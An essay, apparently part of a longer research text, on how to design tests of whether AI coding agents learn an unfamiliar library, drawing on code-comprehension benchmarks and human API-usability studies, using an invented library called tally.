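One objection to altered conventions is that they test obedience. If a prompt says that `+` subtracts, a sensible programmer might suspect a typing error. An agent might ignore the rule for the same reason, or follow it merely to comply. The objection is stronger against swapping `len` and `print`, which few programmers would ever do, than against tally, which counts from one whether or not the agent finds that sensible. Letting the agent run code also helps, because it can then check a rule that looks like a mistake.

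Altered conventions may also be harder for reasons unrelated to habit. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) discusses letter puzzles with a reshuffled alphabet, which require counting positions in the new order. It argues that models failed these puzzles because they were bad at counting, not because they couldn't reason by analogy.

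Each version of the library should therefore be equally complex. In the table above, the changed versions need one more call than the conventional ones, which an agent could forget. The tester can fix this by making the conventional version return a result that needs `to_dict()`, the ordinary pandas call for producing a dictionary, so that every solution ends with an extra call. Counting from one needs no such correction. If anything, `.at(3)` is the more natural way to ask for the third-largest value, so difficulty is a poor explanation for an agent writing `.at(2)`.

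Testing people provides an independent check on whether the changed rules are harder. Wu and colleagues suggested that people might do worse under unfamiliar rules when short of time, but not when they have ample time to reason and revise, though they did not test this. For tally, the best volunteers would be programmers who have never used pandas or a similar library, because habits from those libraries may interfere with people's work too. If these volunteers do equally well with the conventional and the changed rules, the changed rules aren't inherently harder.

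A tester can find out whether an agent doesn't know a rule or knows it but fails to apply it by asking a comprehension question before the agent starts coding. The tester can show the agent the page and the northern totals, and ask what `.at(1)` selects. An agent that answers 70 has not understood the page. One that answers 90 and then writes `.at(2)` for the third-largest total knows the rule but slips back into the habit while programming. The question also draws the agent's attention to the rule, so the tester should ask it in only half of the sessions and compare the two halves.

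The departures should be ones that real libraries contain. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) builds a test called VersionExec from functions that behave differently, or are missing, in an older version of a library. It discards every task whose generated solution runs correctly in both versions, because such a task cannot reveal a mistake about the version. A tester can filter tasks for an invented library the same way, by running a pandas-style solution on the changed version and dropping the task if the solution passes.

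A model may already know both versions of a real library, as with those in GitChameleon. The tester can avoid this by putting a real library's unexpected behavior into an invented one, as tally does with R's counting and Dask's delayed computation. NumPy's slicing could be used the same way. A slice of a Python list is a copy, but a basic slice of a NumPy array shares its data with the original, so changing one changes the other. If tally's groups shared data with the original table, an agent that expected copies could return the right answer and silently alter the company's table of shops. The tests would catch this only if they also compared the table before and after the call.

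## Finding and understanding a library in a long codebase

Tally's documentation fits on one page, but an agent working with a real library often has to find the rules in its source code. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 848 issues from 203 public software projects. On average, the codebase for an issue had 759 files and about 180,000 lines, not counting tests. Successful agents consulted about 1,600 of those lines, in four files.

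Suppose tally has grown too, and its documentation no longer explains how `rank` sorts or how positions count. The agent has to work out both from these files, shown here without the code that delays the computation:

```python
# settings.py
FIRST = 1

# order.py
def rank(values):
    return sorted(values, reverse=True)

# reports/order.py
def rank(values):
    return sorted(values)

# plan.py
from order import rank
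from settings import FIRST

def at(values, n):
    return values[n - FIRST]
```

The call `pour(shops, "region").rank("total").at(3).settle()` still returns 40 for the north, where the totals are 90, 70, 40 and 10, but the agent needs three of the four files to work this out. An agent that reads the wrong `rank` puts the smallest total first and predicts 70. One that never finds `FIRST` and assumes that positions count from zero predicts 10. One that makes both mistakes predicts 90.

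Long codebases make such errors more likely because definitions lie far apart, different functions share a name, and the result of one call depends on several files. An agent has to find the right code and then predict what it does. Many benchmarks instead test whether a model can repeat a piece of code exactly, which is easier and shows that the model can access the text, but not that it understands it.

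### Locating the relevant code

*RepoQA* (2024) tests whether a model can find a function in a long stretch of a project's code from a description of that function. Its 500 problems come from 50 projects. The 33 models it tested are now outdated, but the task is still in use. *OctoLong* (2026), for example, uses it alongside simpler recall tests because models can pass those by matching words.

An agent needs to do more than find a function by its description. A description such as "sorts values from largest to smallest" would lead it to the `rank` in `order.py`, but the agent still wouldn't know that tally uses that one. *RepoProbe* (2026) argues more broadly that RepoQA and two later benchmarks, LongCodeU and LoCoBench, mainly test finding code and coping with length, not answering a developer's questions about behaviour and design. LongCodeU does go somewhat further than RepoQA. According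 to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), it also tests whether models understand the relationships between pieces of code and can follow long documentation.

SWE-Explore tests more recent agents. An agent receives an issue and a project, and returns the five stretches of code it considers most relevant, without fixing the issue. To build the answer key, Zhang and colleagues used only issues that other agents had resolved at least twice. They took the lines that those agents had read in every successful run, had a language model add a few more, and checked the result by hand.

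With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, Anthropic's agent Claude Code selected code from 66.7% of the relevant files but included only 15.4% of the relevant lines. OpenAI's agent Codex selected code from 64.9% of the files and included 19.4% of the lines. A standard keyword search that ranked code by its similarity to the issue selected code from 7.9% of the files.

The line figures understate how well the agents did. In a further test on 150 issues, Zhang and colleagues hid everything except the selected code and asked another agent to make the repair. It succeeded on 59.7% of the issues with the full answer key, 48.0% with Claude Code's selections, and 4.7% with random selections. Claude Code had therefore left out most of the lines in the answer key but kept most of what the repairs required. Agents that solve an issue evidently read a lot of code they don't need.

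*How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) describes agents that search by keyword, find a place where the program calls a function, and stop before they reach its definition. When several functions have similar names, keyword search isn't enough, and the agent also has to know which parts of the program call which. In tally, a search for `rank` finds two definitions, and only the import in `plan.py` shows which one matters.

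The evidence is mixed on whether a map of these connections helps. In SWE-Explore, an agent called CoSIL, which follows the links between functions, found 78.8% of the relevant lines, and its selections led to almost as many repairs as the full answer key. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* tested LocAgent, another agent that uses such a map, on a smaller set of SWE-bench tasks. LocAgent named all the relevant functions within its first five guesses in 59.5% of tasks, compared with 83.2% for Codex, which used keyword searches. How an agent uses the map probably matters more than whether it has one.

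### Repeating code and predicting what it does

Models could repeat code from long contexts by 2024. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) describes a test in which researchers inserted a simple function at various points in a large project and, at the end, asked the model to reproduce it. The model succeeded with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) showed that such a result reveals little about understanding. They distinguish lexical recall, the ability to reproduce code word for word, from semantic recall, the ability to tell what the code does when it runs. They tested both on the same functions, so the choice of code could not explain a difference between them.

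The functions came from CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions whose outputs a model has to predict. The researchers placed each function among 20 to 80 unrelated ones, making contexts of about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and moved it through 11 positions from beginning to end. In the repetition test, they put a unique code in front of every line so that models could not pick out the function by its name.

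The six larger models reproduced more than 95% of the functions regardless of where they appeared in the context. Position had a much larger effect on how accurately the models predicted what the functions returned. Accuracy was highest near the beginning or end of the context and lowest about 60–80% of the way through. The median drop from a model's best position to its worst was 53.36% of its best score. With that drop, a model that scored 60% at its best position would score about 28% at its worst.

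Štorek and colleagues suspected that even this drop understated the problem, because a model can often guess what an ordinary function returns. If a function looks like a sorting routine, the model can sort the input without following the code. They therefore built SemTrace, whose functions do arbitrary arithmetic in an arbitrary order, much like this one:

```python
def f(x):
    out = [0, 0, 0, 0]
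    out[2] = x - 17
    out[0] = x + 52
    out[3] = x - 8
    out[1] = x + 31
    return out

f(40)    # [92, 71, 23, 32]
```

Each sum is easy, but a model can't work out from general programming knowledge that the second number is `x + 31`. On SemTrace, the median loss due to position was 92.73%. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B lost 23.31% of its best score on CRUXEval and 91.38% on SemTrace. Two models dropped to zero, though both had scored below 25% even without other functions around. The JavaScript and PHP results showed the same pattern.

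On SemTrace, the models had trouble using code in the middle of the context, even though they could reproduce functions from any position in contexts of the same length. The task's difficulty alone does not explain this. Without surrounding code, the models could do the arithmetic, and their median score was 86.19%, compared with 55.38% for predicting outputs on CRUXEval.

### Why a model can pass without understanding the code

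Štorek and colleagues tested how far CRUXEval allows guessing by deleting lines from its functions in every possible combination, which gave 71,994 incomplete versions. They compared the models with the Python interpreter, which relies only on the code. The interpreter's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when a single line was missing, and was close to zero when more than 20% of the lines were missing. With half the lines missing, the models' accuracy fell by only 59.74% when predicting outputs from inputs and 44.15% when predicting inputs from outputs.

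The researchers turned this into a measure of how much a task depends on the code:

```
sensitivity = average of (full score − score with lines missing) / full score
```

The average covers the incomplete versions. It is near 1 when models need every line and near 0 when they can do without most of them.

This shows that models can pass many CRUXEval tasks without the complete code, but they may still follow the code carefully when they have all of it. The interpreter is a strict standard for comparison because it stops as soon as it reaches an undefined name, while a human reader could also guess the purpose of a function with a missing line.

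GPT-4.1 was an exception, scoring almost 100% on SemTrace at every position even though it showed a position effect on CRUXEval. A task that a model always passes can't reveal a position effect. The researchers suspected that GPT-4.1 had memorised sums of two-digit numbers, so they tried longer numbers. With four digits, accuracy fell by up to 31 percentage points in the middle of the context, and with six digits the relative loss reached 43%. They took this as support for memorised arithmetic, but two-digit sums may simply have been so easy that the model got them right despite understanding the code in the middle less well.

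All ten models date from April 2025 or earlier and answered without tools, so the size of these losses is weak evidence about current agents. The deletion method is still useful. A tester can remove `settings.py` from tally and ask again what `.at(3)` returns. If the agent still answers 40, it did not get the rule from that file. It may have known tally already, or guessed the rule from the name `FIRST`. A more neutral name would prevent that guess.

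An agent that can run code doesn't need to predict the answer, so the tester should turn off code execution for this test. Prediction still matters in ordinary work because an agent usually runs its program on a few cases and has to judge the others by reading the code.

### Behaviour that depends on several files

SemTrace keeps everything the model needs in one function. *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers behaviour spread across files. The researchers took tests from 14 Python projects, hid the expected value in each, and asked models to supply it. In one example, the shape of an array depends on functions in several files of a climate library. The researchers ran the tests and recorded which files each used, so they could give a model exactly those files.

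DeepSeek-R1, the best of seven models, gave the right value in 69.1% of 858 cases when given only the needed files. When a keyword search chose the files instead, DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.5% with 10,000 tokens of code and 58.3% with 30,000. GPT-4.1-mini scored 66.6% with the needed files, and 54.1% and 55.0% with the search. Tripling the code recovered almost none of the lost accuracy for either model. Newer models have replaced all seven, and the scoring required an exact text match, so some failures were formatting errors.

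Even when given the right files, DeepSeek-R1 failed in nearly a third of cases, so locating code was not the only problem. When Wang and colleagues gave the tests new inputs, every model's score fell by 3 to 9 points. They attribute this to memorised answers, but their software had instructions to make the new tests more complex, so added difficulty may explain part of the drop.

*RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairs from SWE-bench Verified, first checking how much of a project they usually read. GPT-5 had opened only one file in 53.8% of its successful repairs, so success on that benchmark is poor evidence that an agent can work out how code behaves by combining information from several files.

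The researchers then changed the projects without changing what the programs did. They routed imports through a chain of four extra files, moved constants into separate data files, renamed the file that needed repair, and placed slightly altered copies of it nearby. The average success rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 held up best, falling from 75.2% to 63.2%.

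These changes resemble the difficulties in the tally example, where a constant is defined in another file and two functions share a name. However, these projects were in the models' training data, so the changes probably also interfered with recall of the original code. Making the same changes to an invented library would avoid this problem.

Li and colleagues also found that agents with more files to read tended to keep exploring instead of starting the repair. Agents did better when they first summarised how the relevant files fitted together and then worked from the summary. For tally, a tester could ask for such a summary and check whether it names the right `rank`.

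### Length as an alternative explanation

When a test compares a new library with a familiar one, the prompt for the new library is usually longer. An agent can use pandas from memory, but it needs tally's documentation or source code in its context. If it does worse with tally, that may be because the library is new or because there is more text to read.

Older models lost a lot of accuracy in long contexts. *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) tested code comprehension and repair with up to a million tokens. As contexts grew, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 29% to 3%, and Qwen2.5's fell from 70.2% to 40%. Both models are long out of date. The comprehension questions also have four options, as *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so random guessing would score about 25%.

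Such drops don't show whether a model failed to find the information or failed to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays into short problems, between the information and the question. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, could still repeat the text of 970 out of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%.

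Scores also fell when blank space replaced the essays, and when the information was right beside the question. With two small models, the researchers blocked all attention to the padding, so the models could use only the information and the question, but the padding still kept the two further apart. Scores still fell on all four tasks. They fell less for the larger commercial models of the time. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 3.1 points on a set of Python exercises and Gemini 2.0 lost 1.8. The effect may be smaller still in current models, but a tester can't assume it has disappeared.

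To control for length, the tester can give the agent equal amounts of text for both libraries. In one condition, the agent sees only the passages that the task needs, about 1,000 tokens. In the other, the same passages stand among irrelevant text that brings the total to 40,000 tokens. Suppose these are the pass rates:

| | Needed passages only | Same passages in 40,000 tokens | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
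| pandas | 92% | 84% | 8 points |
| tally | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

Comparing pandas with the short text to tally with the long text would give a gap of 22 points, but the gap is only 12 points when both have the short text and 14 when both have the long one. The pandas score drops 8 points with the long text, mainly because of length and distraction, since the agent hardly needs the passages on pandas. The tally score drops 10 points. The extra 2 points estimate how much having to find the passages lowers the score, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

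The tester should count tokens with each model's own tokenizer, since texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. *LOCA-bench* (2026) keeps an agent's task fixed and enlarges only the environment the agent has to explore, so a drop in score can't come from a harder task.

The kind of padding also matters. Blank space mainly adds length, unrelated code adds distraction, and functions that resemble the right one, such as a second `rank`, add the risk of confusion. Štorek and colleagues used only unrelated functions. They expected related ones to do more harm but did not test this. Testing all three kinds at the same length can show which of them causes the drop. Something in the code, such as an import, must show which of the similar functions the library uses, or the task can't be solved.

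The tester also needs to control where each library's rules appear in the context. If the rules for tally are always in the middle and those for pandas at the beginning, an effect of position will look like an effect of novelty. The tester can shuffle the order of the files for every run, or place the needed passages at the beginning, middle and end equally often for both libraries.

The condition with just the needed passages works only if those passages are complete. In SWE-Explore, Zhang and colleagues removed part of the needed code, with or without irrelevant code in its place. On the easier of two sets of issues, success rose sharply when the agent had 75% of the needed code instead of 50%. With at least 75%, irrelevant code made little difference. An agent that lacks one rule may therefore fail as badly as one that lacks several, and the tester could mistake that failure for an inability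 to learn.

Those agents also did slightly worse with a quarter of the needed code than with none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents given no code relied on what they remembered of these well-known projects. This is another reason to prefer an invented library, where agents given no material are less likely to score points from memory.

Du and colleagues' remedy can serve as a further check. They asked a model to copy out the relevant information, then gave it only that copy and the question in a fresh prompt. When the original prompt included about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised the score of Mistral 7B, another small model, on a set of maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. If an agent fails when given all of tally's code but passes when given only the excerpts it copied out, it had found the right passages, and the length of the context was the more likely cause of the failure.

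### Reading everything or searching for it

At roughly ten tokens per line, the average project in SWE-Explore would be nearly two million tokens long, about twice the length of the longest contexts in LongCodeBench. When a library is small enough to fit in the prompt, the tester can either include all of it or let the agent search it.

When every file is in the prompt, the agent doesn't need to open any, but *CodeCompass* (2026) argues that it can still overlook a file because nothing indicates that the file is relevant. In the tally example, the task doesn't mention `settings.py`, and the agent learns of it only by reading `plan.py`. An agent that searches may be more likely to find such a file, because each file it opens can lead it to the next.

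A single automatic search lacks this advantage. Its results in SWE-Explore were far below those of the agents, and searching also lowered scores in NovelAPIBench. So when an agent does badly with search results that other software picked, the search may be at fault. A tester can check this by adding the condition with only the needed passages. If the agent passes there but fails when it searches for itself, the tester can check the log to see whether it ever opened `order.py` and `settings.py`, though an agent may open a file without using the functions in it.

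Agents take more actions to search an unfamiliar project, even when its code is equivalent to a familiar one's. Chen and colleagues, who found that agents repaired renamed projects more slowly, also had agents answer questions about such projects. Answer quality fell by up to 4.64 points, and the number of actions rose by 18% to 43%. An agent with a tight limit on its actions may therefore do worse on a new library because it reaches the limit before it has read enough.

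*Skip the Compressor* (2026) recommends comparing ways of supplying code at equal budgets, by whether the final program passes its tests. Otherwise an agent may look better at learning because it read ten times as much. The paper also warns that compressing code can alter lines the agent has to edit. In one example, a model rewrote a line that did not exist in the file. This risk is greater for a new library than for a familiar one like pandas, because the agent can't fill in missing details from memory.

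Many harnesses also shorten an agent's history when it grows too long. *CliffCompaction* (2026) does this by cutting down old tool calls and their outputs, and reports that agents did as well as with their full history, or better, at lower cost. But those outputs include files the agent has read, so an agent might read `FIRST = 1` early on and no longer have it in context an hour later, when it writes `.at(2)`. If the log records only which files the agent opened, this looks like a failure to understand the library. The tester therefore also needs a record of what was still in the agent's context when it wrote the code.

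## What studies of human API users contribute

Since the late 1990s, researchers in the field of API usability have studied how programmers learn unfamiliar libraries. They usually aim to improve the libraries, so in a typical study they change the library and observe how this affects programmers. Tests of AI agents evaluate the learner instead, but they can use the same methods, because a finished program doesn't show how a person or an agent arrived at it.

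### How researchers study programmers

In the simplest experiment, researchers time people doing the same task with two versions of a library. *Comparing API Design Choices with Usability Studies* (Stylos, Clarke and Myers, 2006) proposed studying a single design choice this way, from several angles, so that the result would apply to any library whose designers face the same choice.

Task times show which version is harder but not why, so researchers often ask participants to think aloud. In an early study by McLellan and colleagues, four programmers read an example program of about 2,300 lines and said what they would need to know about the library to write something similar. Their questions about the program became the basis for a redesign of the library, according to Grill, Polacek and Tscheligi in *Methods towards API Usability* (2012).

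Researchers can describe what they observe using the vocabulary of the cognitive dimensions framework, which Thomas Green and Marian Petre developed for programming languages and Steven Clarke of Microsoft applied to APIs. One dimension is consistency, or how much of a library a programmer can guess after learning part of it. Tally would be inconsistent if `at` counted from one and another function counted from zero. Another dimension is premature commitment, which occurs when programmers have to make a decision about using a library before they have the information they need.

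In an expert review, specialists check the library against a list of guidelines, without test users. According to earlier research that Grill and colleagues cite, three to five specialists find about 60% of an API's usability problems. In their own case study, four experts checked a software framework against 16 guidelines, and developers then tried it in a one-day workshop. The experts mainly found structural problems, while the workshop mainly revealed problems with errors and exceptions. A tester who looks for traps in tally only by reading its documentation will therefore probably miss some that appear when code runs.

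Most of these studies last an hour or two, which is too short to see understanding change. *The Concept Maps Method as a Tool to Evaluate the Usability of APIs* (Gerken, Jetter and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to track it over a longer period. Participants pin cards for the library's concepts and the parts of their own program to a board, and draw labelled connections between them. They return, for example once a week for five weeks, to correct the same map. The researchers can compare each version with a map drawn by experts. If a programmer first draws tally's `rank` as producing a list, and two weeks later redraws it as producing a plan, they have learned about delayed computation in between.

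### Experiments with unfamiliar designs

The best-known experiments concern how a program creates an object, a bundle of data together with the functions that work on it. In Java, programmers normally call the object's constructor. Some libraries use a factory instead, which is separate code that makes the object:

```
socket = new Socket()              constructor
socket = SocketFactory.create()    factory
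```

Ellis, Stylos and Myers (2007) gave expert Java programmers five programming and debugging tasks to compare factories with constructors. In one comparison, the participants took 20 minutes 5 seconds with a factory and 9 minutes 31 seconds with a constructor. In another, they took 7 minutes 10 seconds with a factory and 1 minute 20 seconds with a constructor. *Improving API Documentation Using API Usage Information* (Stylos, Faulring and colleagues, 2009) explains that programmers first had to realise that the object needed something other than a constructor, and that some never did.

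The difficulty depends on how a person works. Microsoft's *Factory design pattern and usability* describes "opportunistic" programmers, who create an object first and then use their editor to list what the object can do. Without a constructor, they can't take the first step. "Systematic" programmers, who study the design before writing code, have less trouble.

Stylos and Clarke (2007) tested whether constructors should require parameters. They expected required parameters to help, since a constructor that requires a recipient for a mail message makes it impossible to forget one. Professional programmers did better without required parameters, as Wilson (2011) reports in *Usability Implications of Requiring Parameters in Objects' Constructors*. The programmers preferred to create an empty object, set its properties one at a time and then use it. Required parameters interfered with this way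 of exploring, a case of premature commitment. *Fear and Loathing in Programming La La Land*, a mailing-list post, quotes a passage from the study reporting that opportunistic programmers still had difficulty after repeated exposure. The post objects that the participants worked in Microsoft's .NET, where constructors with parameters are ordinary, so their surprise may reflect the participants more than the design. The result may also not carry over to Python, where a call can name each of its arguments and is easier to read.

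In a small 2008 lab study, Stylos and Myers compared versions of three APIs that differed in which class held a function. Programmers who want to send an email tend to start from the message, so `message.send(server)` shows them that they need a server, while `server.send(message)` requires them to find the server first. They were between 2.4 and 11.2 times faster when the function was on the class where they expected it.

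Other research starts from the difficulties programmers report. Martin Robillard surveyed 83 developers and sorted the obstacles they described into 11 categories, which Grill and colleagues list under the headings of resources, structure, background, technical environment and process. A later field study of 440 professional developers again found severe problems with documentation. An agent may likewise fail because of the documentation page it was reading, so it is worth having a few programmers try the page first.

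Old knowledge can also interfere with people's programming. Shrestha, Botta and colleagues, in *Here We Go Again* (2020), examined 450 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, covering 18 languages, and found 276 instances of interference from languages the programmers already knew. Because people post questions when they are stuck, this 61% share doesn't measure how often programmers make such mistakes in general. It does show that interference is common among humans, so an agent that treats tally like pandas is making the kind of mistake people make too.

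### Why an easy library is a weak test

In several of these experiments, the easier design was the one people would have come up with themselves. When Ellis and colleagues asked participants to design an API on blank paper, nobody designed a factory. When Stylos and Clarke's participants wrote code for an imaginary API, they all created an empty object and then filled it in.

Stylos and colleagues built Jadeite, a documentation system that lists functions that programmers expect but that don't exist, such as `send` on the message class, and directs the reader to the right place. It also shows the most common way to create each object and displays popular classes in larger type. Programmers did common tasks about three times faster with Jadeite than with the standard documentation for the same library.

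Ease of use therefore partly measures how well a library matches a programmer's expectations. A factory also adds something to find, so it would take a little longer to use even for a programmer who expected it. The effect of expectations complicates a test of learning, because an agent that quickly masters a library built the way it would have guessed may have learned almost nothing.

A tester can find out in advance where this will happen. Gerken and colleagues describe a method in which participants write the code they would expect to work, then attempt the same task with the real library. An agent can do the same. It is told only that tally is a Python table library, and it writes a program for the third-largest total in each region. If it passes the column name as `"region"`, the tester can't use tasks to show that it learned this from the page. If it leaves out `settle()` and asks for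 position 2, those are the points to test. Results differ between models, so the tester has to repeat the exercise for each one.

### From stopwatch to log

Time is a poor measure for agents, because it depends on the speed of the servers. Their logs offer better ones:

| Measure | How to count it for tally | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the first correct call | Actions before the agent first uses the library's functions correctly | A lucky guess |
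| Documentation lookups | How often the agent opens tally's page or source files | A page still in context needs no second look |
| Repeated errors | How often a mistake returns after the agent has corrected it | Later tasks that give no chance to make it |
| Predictions | Share of outputs the agent states correctly before running the code | Outputs that pandas habits also predict |
| Savings | Fall in the number of steps after an earlier task with the library | General practice with the harness |

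The rate of repeated errors should be calculated only over tasks where the error could recur. Suppose an agent corrects `.at(2)` in its first task and then gets four more tasks that require a position. If it makes the mistake again in two of them, its repeat rate is 50%, even if it repairs both programs and passes. Dividing by all tasks would make the agent look better whenever the tester added tasks that don't require a position.

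The idea of savings comes from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in the 1880s measured his memory by how much less effort it took to relearn a list. In its original form it concerns relearning the same material, but it adapts easily to a new task with the same library:

```
savings = (steps at the start − steps after an earlier task) / steps at the start
```

Suppose a tally task takes an agent 10 steps at the start of a session and 4 steps after another tally task, a saving of 60%. To see how much of the saving comes from experience with tally, the tester runs the same task after a task that uses a different unfamiliar library. If it now takes 7 steps, three of the six saved steps came from general practice, such as finding out where the files are, and the other three from experience with tally.

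Agents have two advantages over people as participants. A person who has used the version with a constructor can't forget it before trying the version with a factory, so researchers have to split people into groups or vary the order. An agent can start both versions from the same blank session. The tester can also copy an agent's session halfway through and ask questions in the copy, such as what `.at(1)` returns or how tally's functions depend on one another, without affecting the original. Asking people such questions may change what they learn next.

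A thousand sessions with one model give a precise estimate of how that model behaves, but no information about how much models differ.

### A learning curve for tally

Plotting effort against experience gives a learning curve. In the sketch below, three imaginary agents each work through ten tally tasks in one continuous session. Each number is how many times an agent ran its code on a task, up to and including the first correct program. The tasks use different combinations of functions, and the seventh is the first to need `skip`, which leaves out values but doesn't renumber the rest.

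```
task                            1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10   total
keeps what it learns            5  3  2  1  1  1  3  2  1  1    20
repairs each program afresh     4  4  3  4  4  3  4  4  4  3    37
right from the start            1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1    10
```

All three agents pass every task, so pass rates don't distinguish them. If the tester stops after the first task, the agent that repairs each program afresh looks slightly better than the one that learns. But it keeps repeating its errors on later tasks, which means it corrects programs without retaining the rules. The rise at task 7 helps distinguish learning from mere familiarity. An agent that had only got used to the harness, or to copying its own earlier solutions, would also have trouble with `skip`, but it would have no reason to recover so quickly on the new combinations that follow.

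The flat row of ones is ambiguous because a curve cannot show learning when there is no room for improvement. The agent may have read the page carefully and applied it, or it may have already known tally, and only the no-documentation baseline can distinguish these explanations.

Effort can also fall without any learning if the easy tasks come last, so task order should vary between sessions, except for the point at which `skip` appears. Averaging the curves hides sudden changes. If a rule is grasped at the second task in half the sessions and at the sixth in the other half, the average declines gradually even though effort dropped suddenly in each session. It's better to look at individual sessions before averaging them.

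Counting the effort spent on failed tasks makes an agent that gives up after two runs look more efficient than one that succeeds after five, but leaving those tasks out makes the curve look better as more of them fail. The safest choice is to report the success rate next to the effort on successful tasks and give every agent the same limit on runs.

### Models as test developers

Some researchers reverse the method and use models to judge libraries. In *ADK Arena*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, learn 51 Python frameworks for building AI agents. Each agent wrote a program with every framework for each of four benchmarks, 408 programs in all, and had five minutes per program. A program passed if it got through automatic checks, a trial run with a real model, and the start of a real benchmark task, even if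 it did not solve the task. Of the programs, 57% passed.

Huang and colleagues use the average cost of writing a program, which ranged from $0.60 to $3.40 depending on the framework, as a proxy for how complex the framework's API is. But a low cost can mean either that a framework is easy to use or that it is so hard to use that the developer gives up. Langroid was among the cheapest frameworks in their results, at $0.24 to $0.69 per attempt, but it produced no working program because the developer could not work out how to start and stopped early. MCP Agent cost $3.39 with GPT-5.4 and succeeded on three of the four benchmarks.

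The scores depend on the test developer as well as the framework. With a framework called FastAgent, GPT-5.4 failed on all four benchmarks and Opus passed on all four. With Griptape, GPT-5.4 passed on three and Opus on none. Each combination had only one attempt, so chance accounts for some, but not all, of the difference.

In a second experiment, the agents received only documentation, only source code, or neither. This time a program also had to make real use of the framework, not just wrap a thin layer around a model call:

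| Material | Programs that passed and used the framework |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 28% |
| Source code only | 40% |
| Neither | 33% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that documentation, source code and remembered knowledge can largely replace one another. That may be true for well-known frameworks, but the frameworks that agents could use without material tended to be popular, with a median download rank of 22nd, against 34th for those where they failed. So the 33% mostly reflects recall, and would presumably be far lower for a library like tally. The validator also helped, since it detected more than 70 kinds of error and suggested a repair for each.

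Surprisingly, agents did worse with documentation than with nothing, but the gap of five percentage points could be chance, since its standard error is about three points if the programs are treated as independent. The 12-point gap between documentation and source code is less likely to be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents copied the short starter examples in the documentation and hardly adapted them. If so, a page with one minimal example, like tally's, could hold an agent back on tasks that need more than the example shows.

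*OSS-UAgent* (Meng, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses four prompts to imitate developers with different levels of experience. The "junior" prompt contains only the task. The "intermediate" prompt adds the names of functions and parameters, the "senior" prompt adds explanations and examples, and the "expert" prompt adds an outline of the algorithm. Another model then scores the code for correctness, readability and compliance (how closely it follows a standard solution). The system also disguises the names of the library and its main functions to limit the effect of familiarity.

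These levels vary the information given to the model, not its experience. A model told "you are a beginner" still has everything it learned in training, and a real junior developer can open the documentation. The four prompts are closer to the experiments that gave models one kind of material at a time, and would be useful if described that way. Meng and colleagues demonstrate the system on graph-analysis software but report no scores from it.

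### Whether agents struggle where people do

Neither project compared its agents with human developers. Huang and colleagues support the analogy with studies in which models and people agreed when judging answers, but judging an answer is different from learning a library.

People and models probably have some of the same difficulties with an unfamiliar library. Models learned to program from code that people wrote, so they follow many of the conventions people expect, and in both cases knowledge of familiar libraries interferes with using a new one. A function in an unexpected place or an inconsistent rule is likely to cause errors for both.

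I would expect agents and human programmers to differ in the factory experiment. *Usability Analysis of Programming Assistants* reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 32 programmers learned an unfamiliar API, and concludes that automatic completion in the editor helped mainly by giving access to information, not by saving typing. Programmers who explore through completion get stuck when there is no constructor to start from. An agent can search all the source files for the word "socket" in one step, and its training data contains many factories. However, a harness can shorten an agent's notes mid-task without notice, which doesn't happen to people.

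Testers can find out whether programmers and agents struggle with the same tasks by giving both groups the same set and comparing which ones each finds hard. Suppose 20 programmers and an agent attempt 30 tally tasks. The tester splits the programmers into two halves and correlates task difficulty between them. If that correlation is 0.8 and the correlation between the programmers and the agent is 0.4, the agent has trouble with noticeably different tasks. Without the comparison between the two halves, 0.4 might only mean that the measurements are noisy. Until someone runs this test, costs like those in *ADK Arena* are best read as showing which libraries are hard for a particular agent.

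### What an agent says and what it does

Study participants who think aloud leave things out and rationalise, so transcripts of what they say are an imperfect record of their thinking. A reasoning model's written thoughts look like such a transcript, but they are even harder to interpret because they may not describe the process that produced the code, and some companies show only a summary of them.

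An agent might write that tally counts from one, so the third-largest total is at position 3, and then submit `.at(3)`. It may have taken the rule from the page, remembered it from training, or copied the number from an earlier solution and added a justification. GPT-4's results with the version of Python that counts from one also showed that stating a rule doesn't prove a model can use it.

An agent's actions are better evidence than its later explanations because they rule out some accounts of how it worked. If the log shows that the agent ran `.at(2)`, saw 70 and changed the number, it was not applying the rule at first, whatever it wrote afterwards. But actions are incomplete evidence too, since an agent can open a page and ignore it.

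The tester can close some of these gaps by testing the agent's stated reason. If the agent attributes the rule to the page, the tester restarts the session from the same point with a version of tally that counts from zero and a page that matches it. If the agent's first draft still uses `.at(3)`, the agent was not following the page.

An agent's stated reasoning is most convincing when it contains information the agent was never given, such as the Django version that GPT-5.2 recalled in OpenAI's audit. The model may have had other reasons for the code it wrote, but it must have got that information from outside the task.

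## Whether the agent uses the library or works around it

The program with loops in the first tally example passed without ever calling tally. A tester needs a measure other than the pass rate to catch such a program. Researchers have compared the size of agents' programs with an expert's, checked which functions the programs call, and disabled parts of a library to see whether anything changes.

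### How much code the library saves

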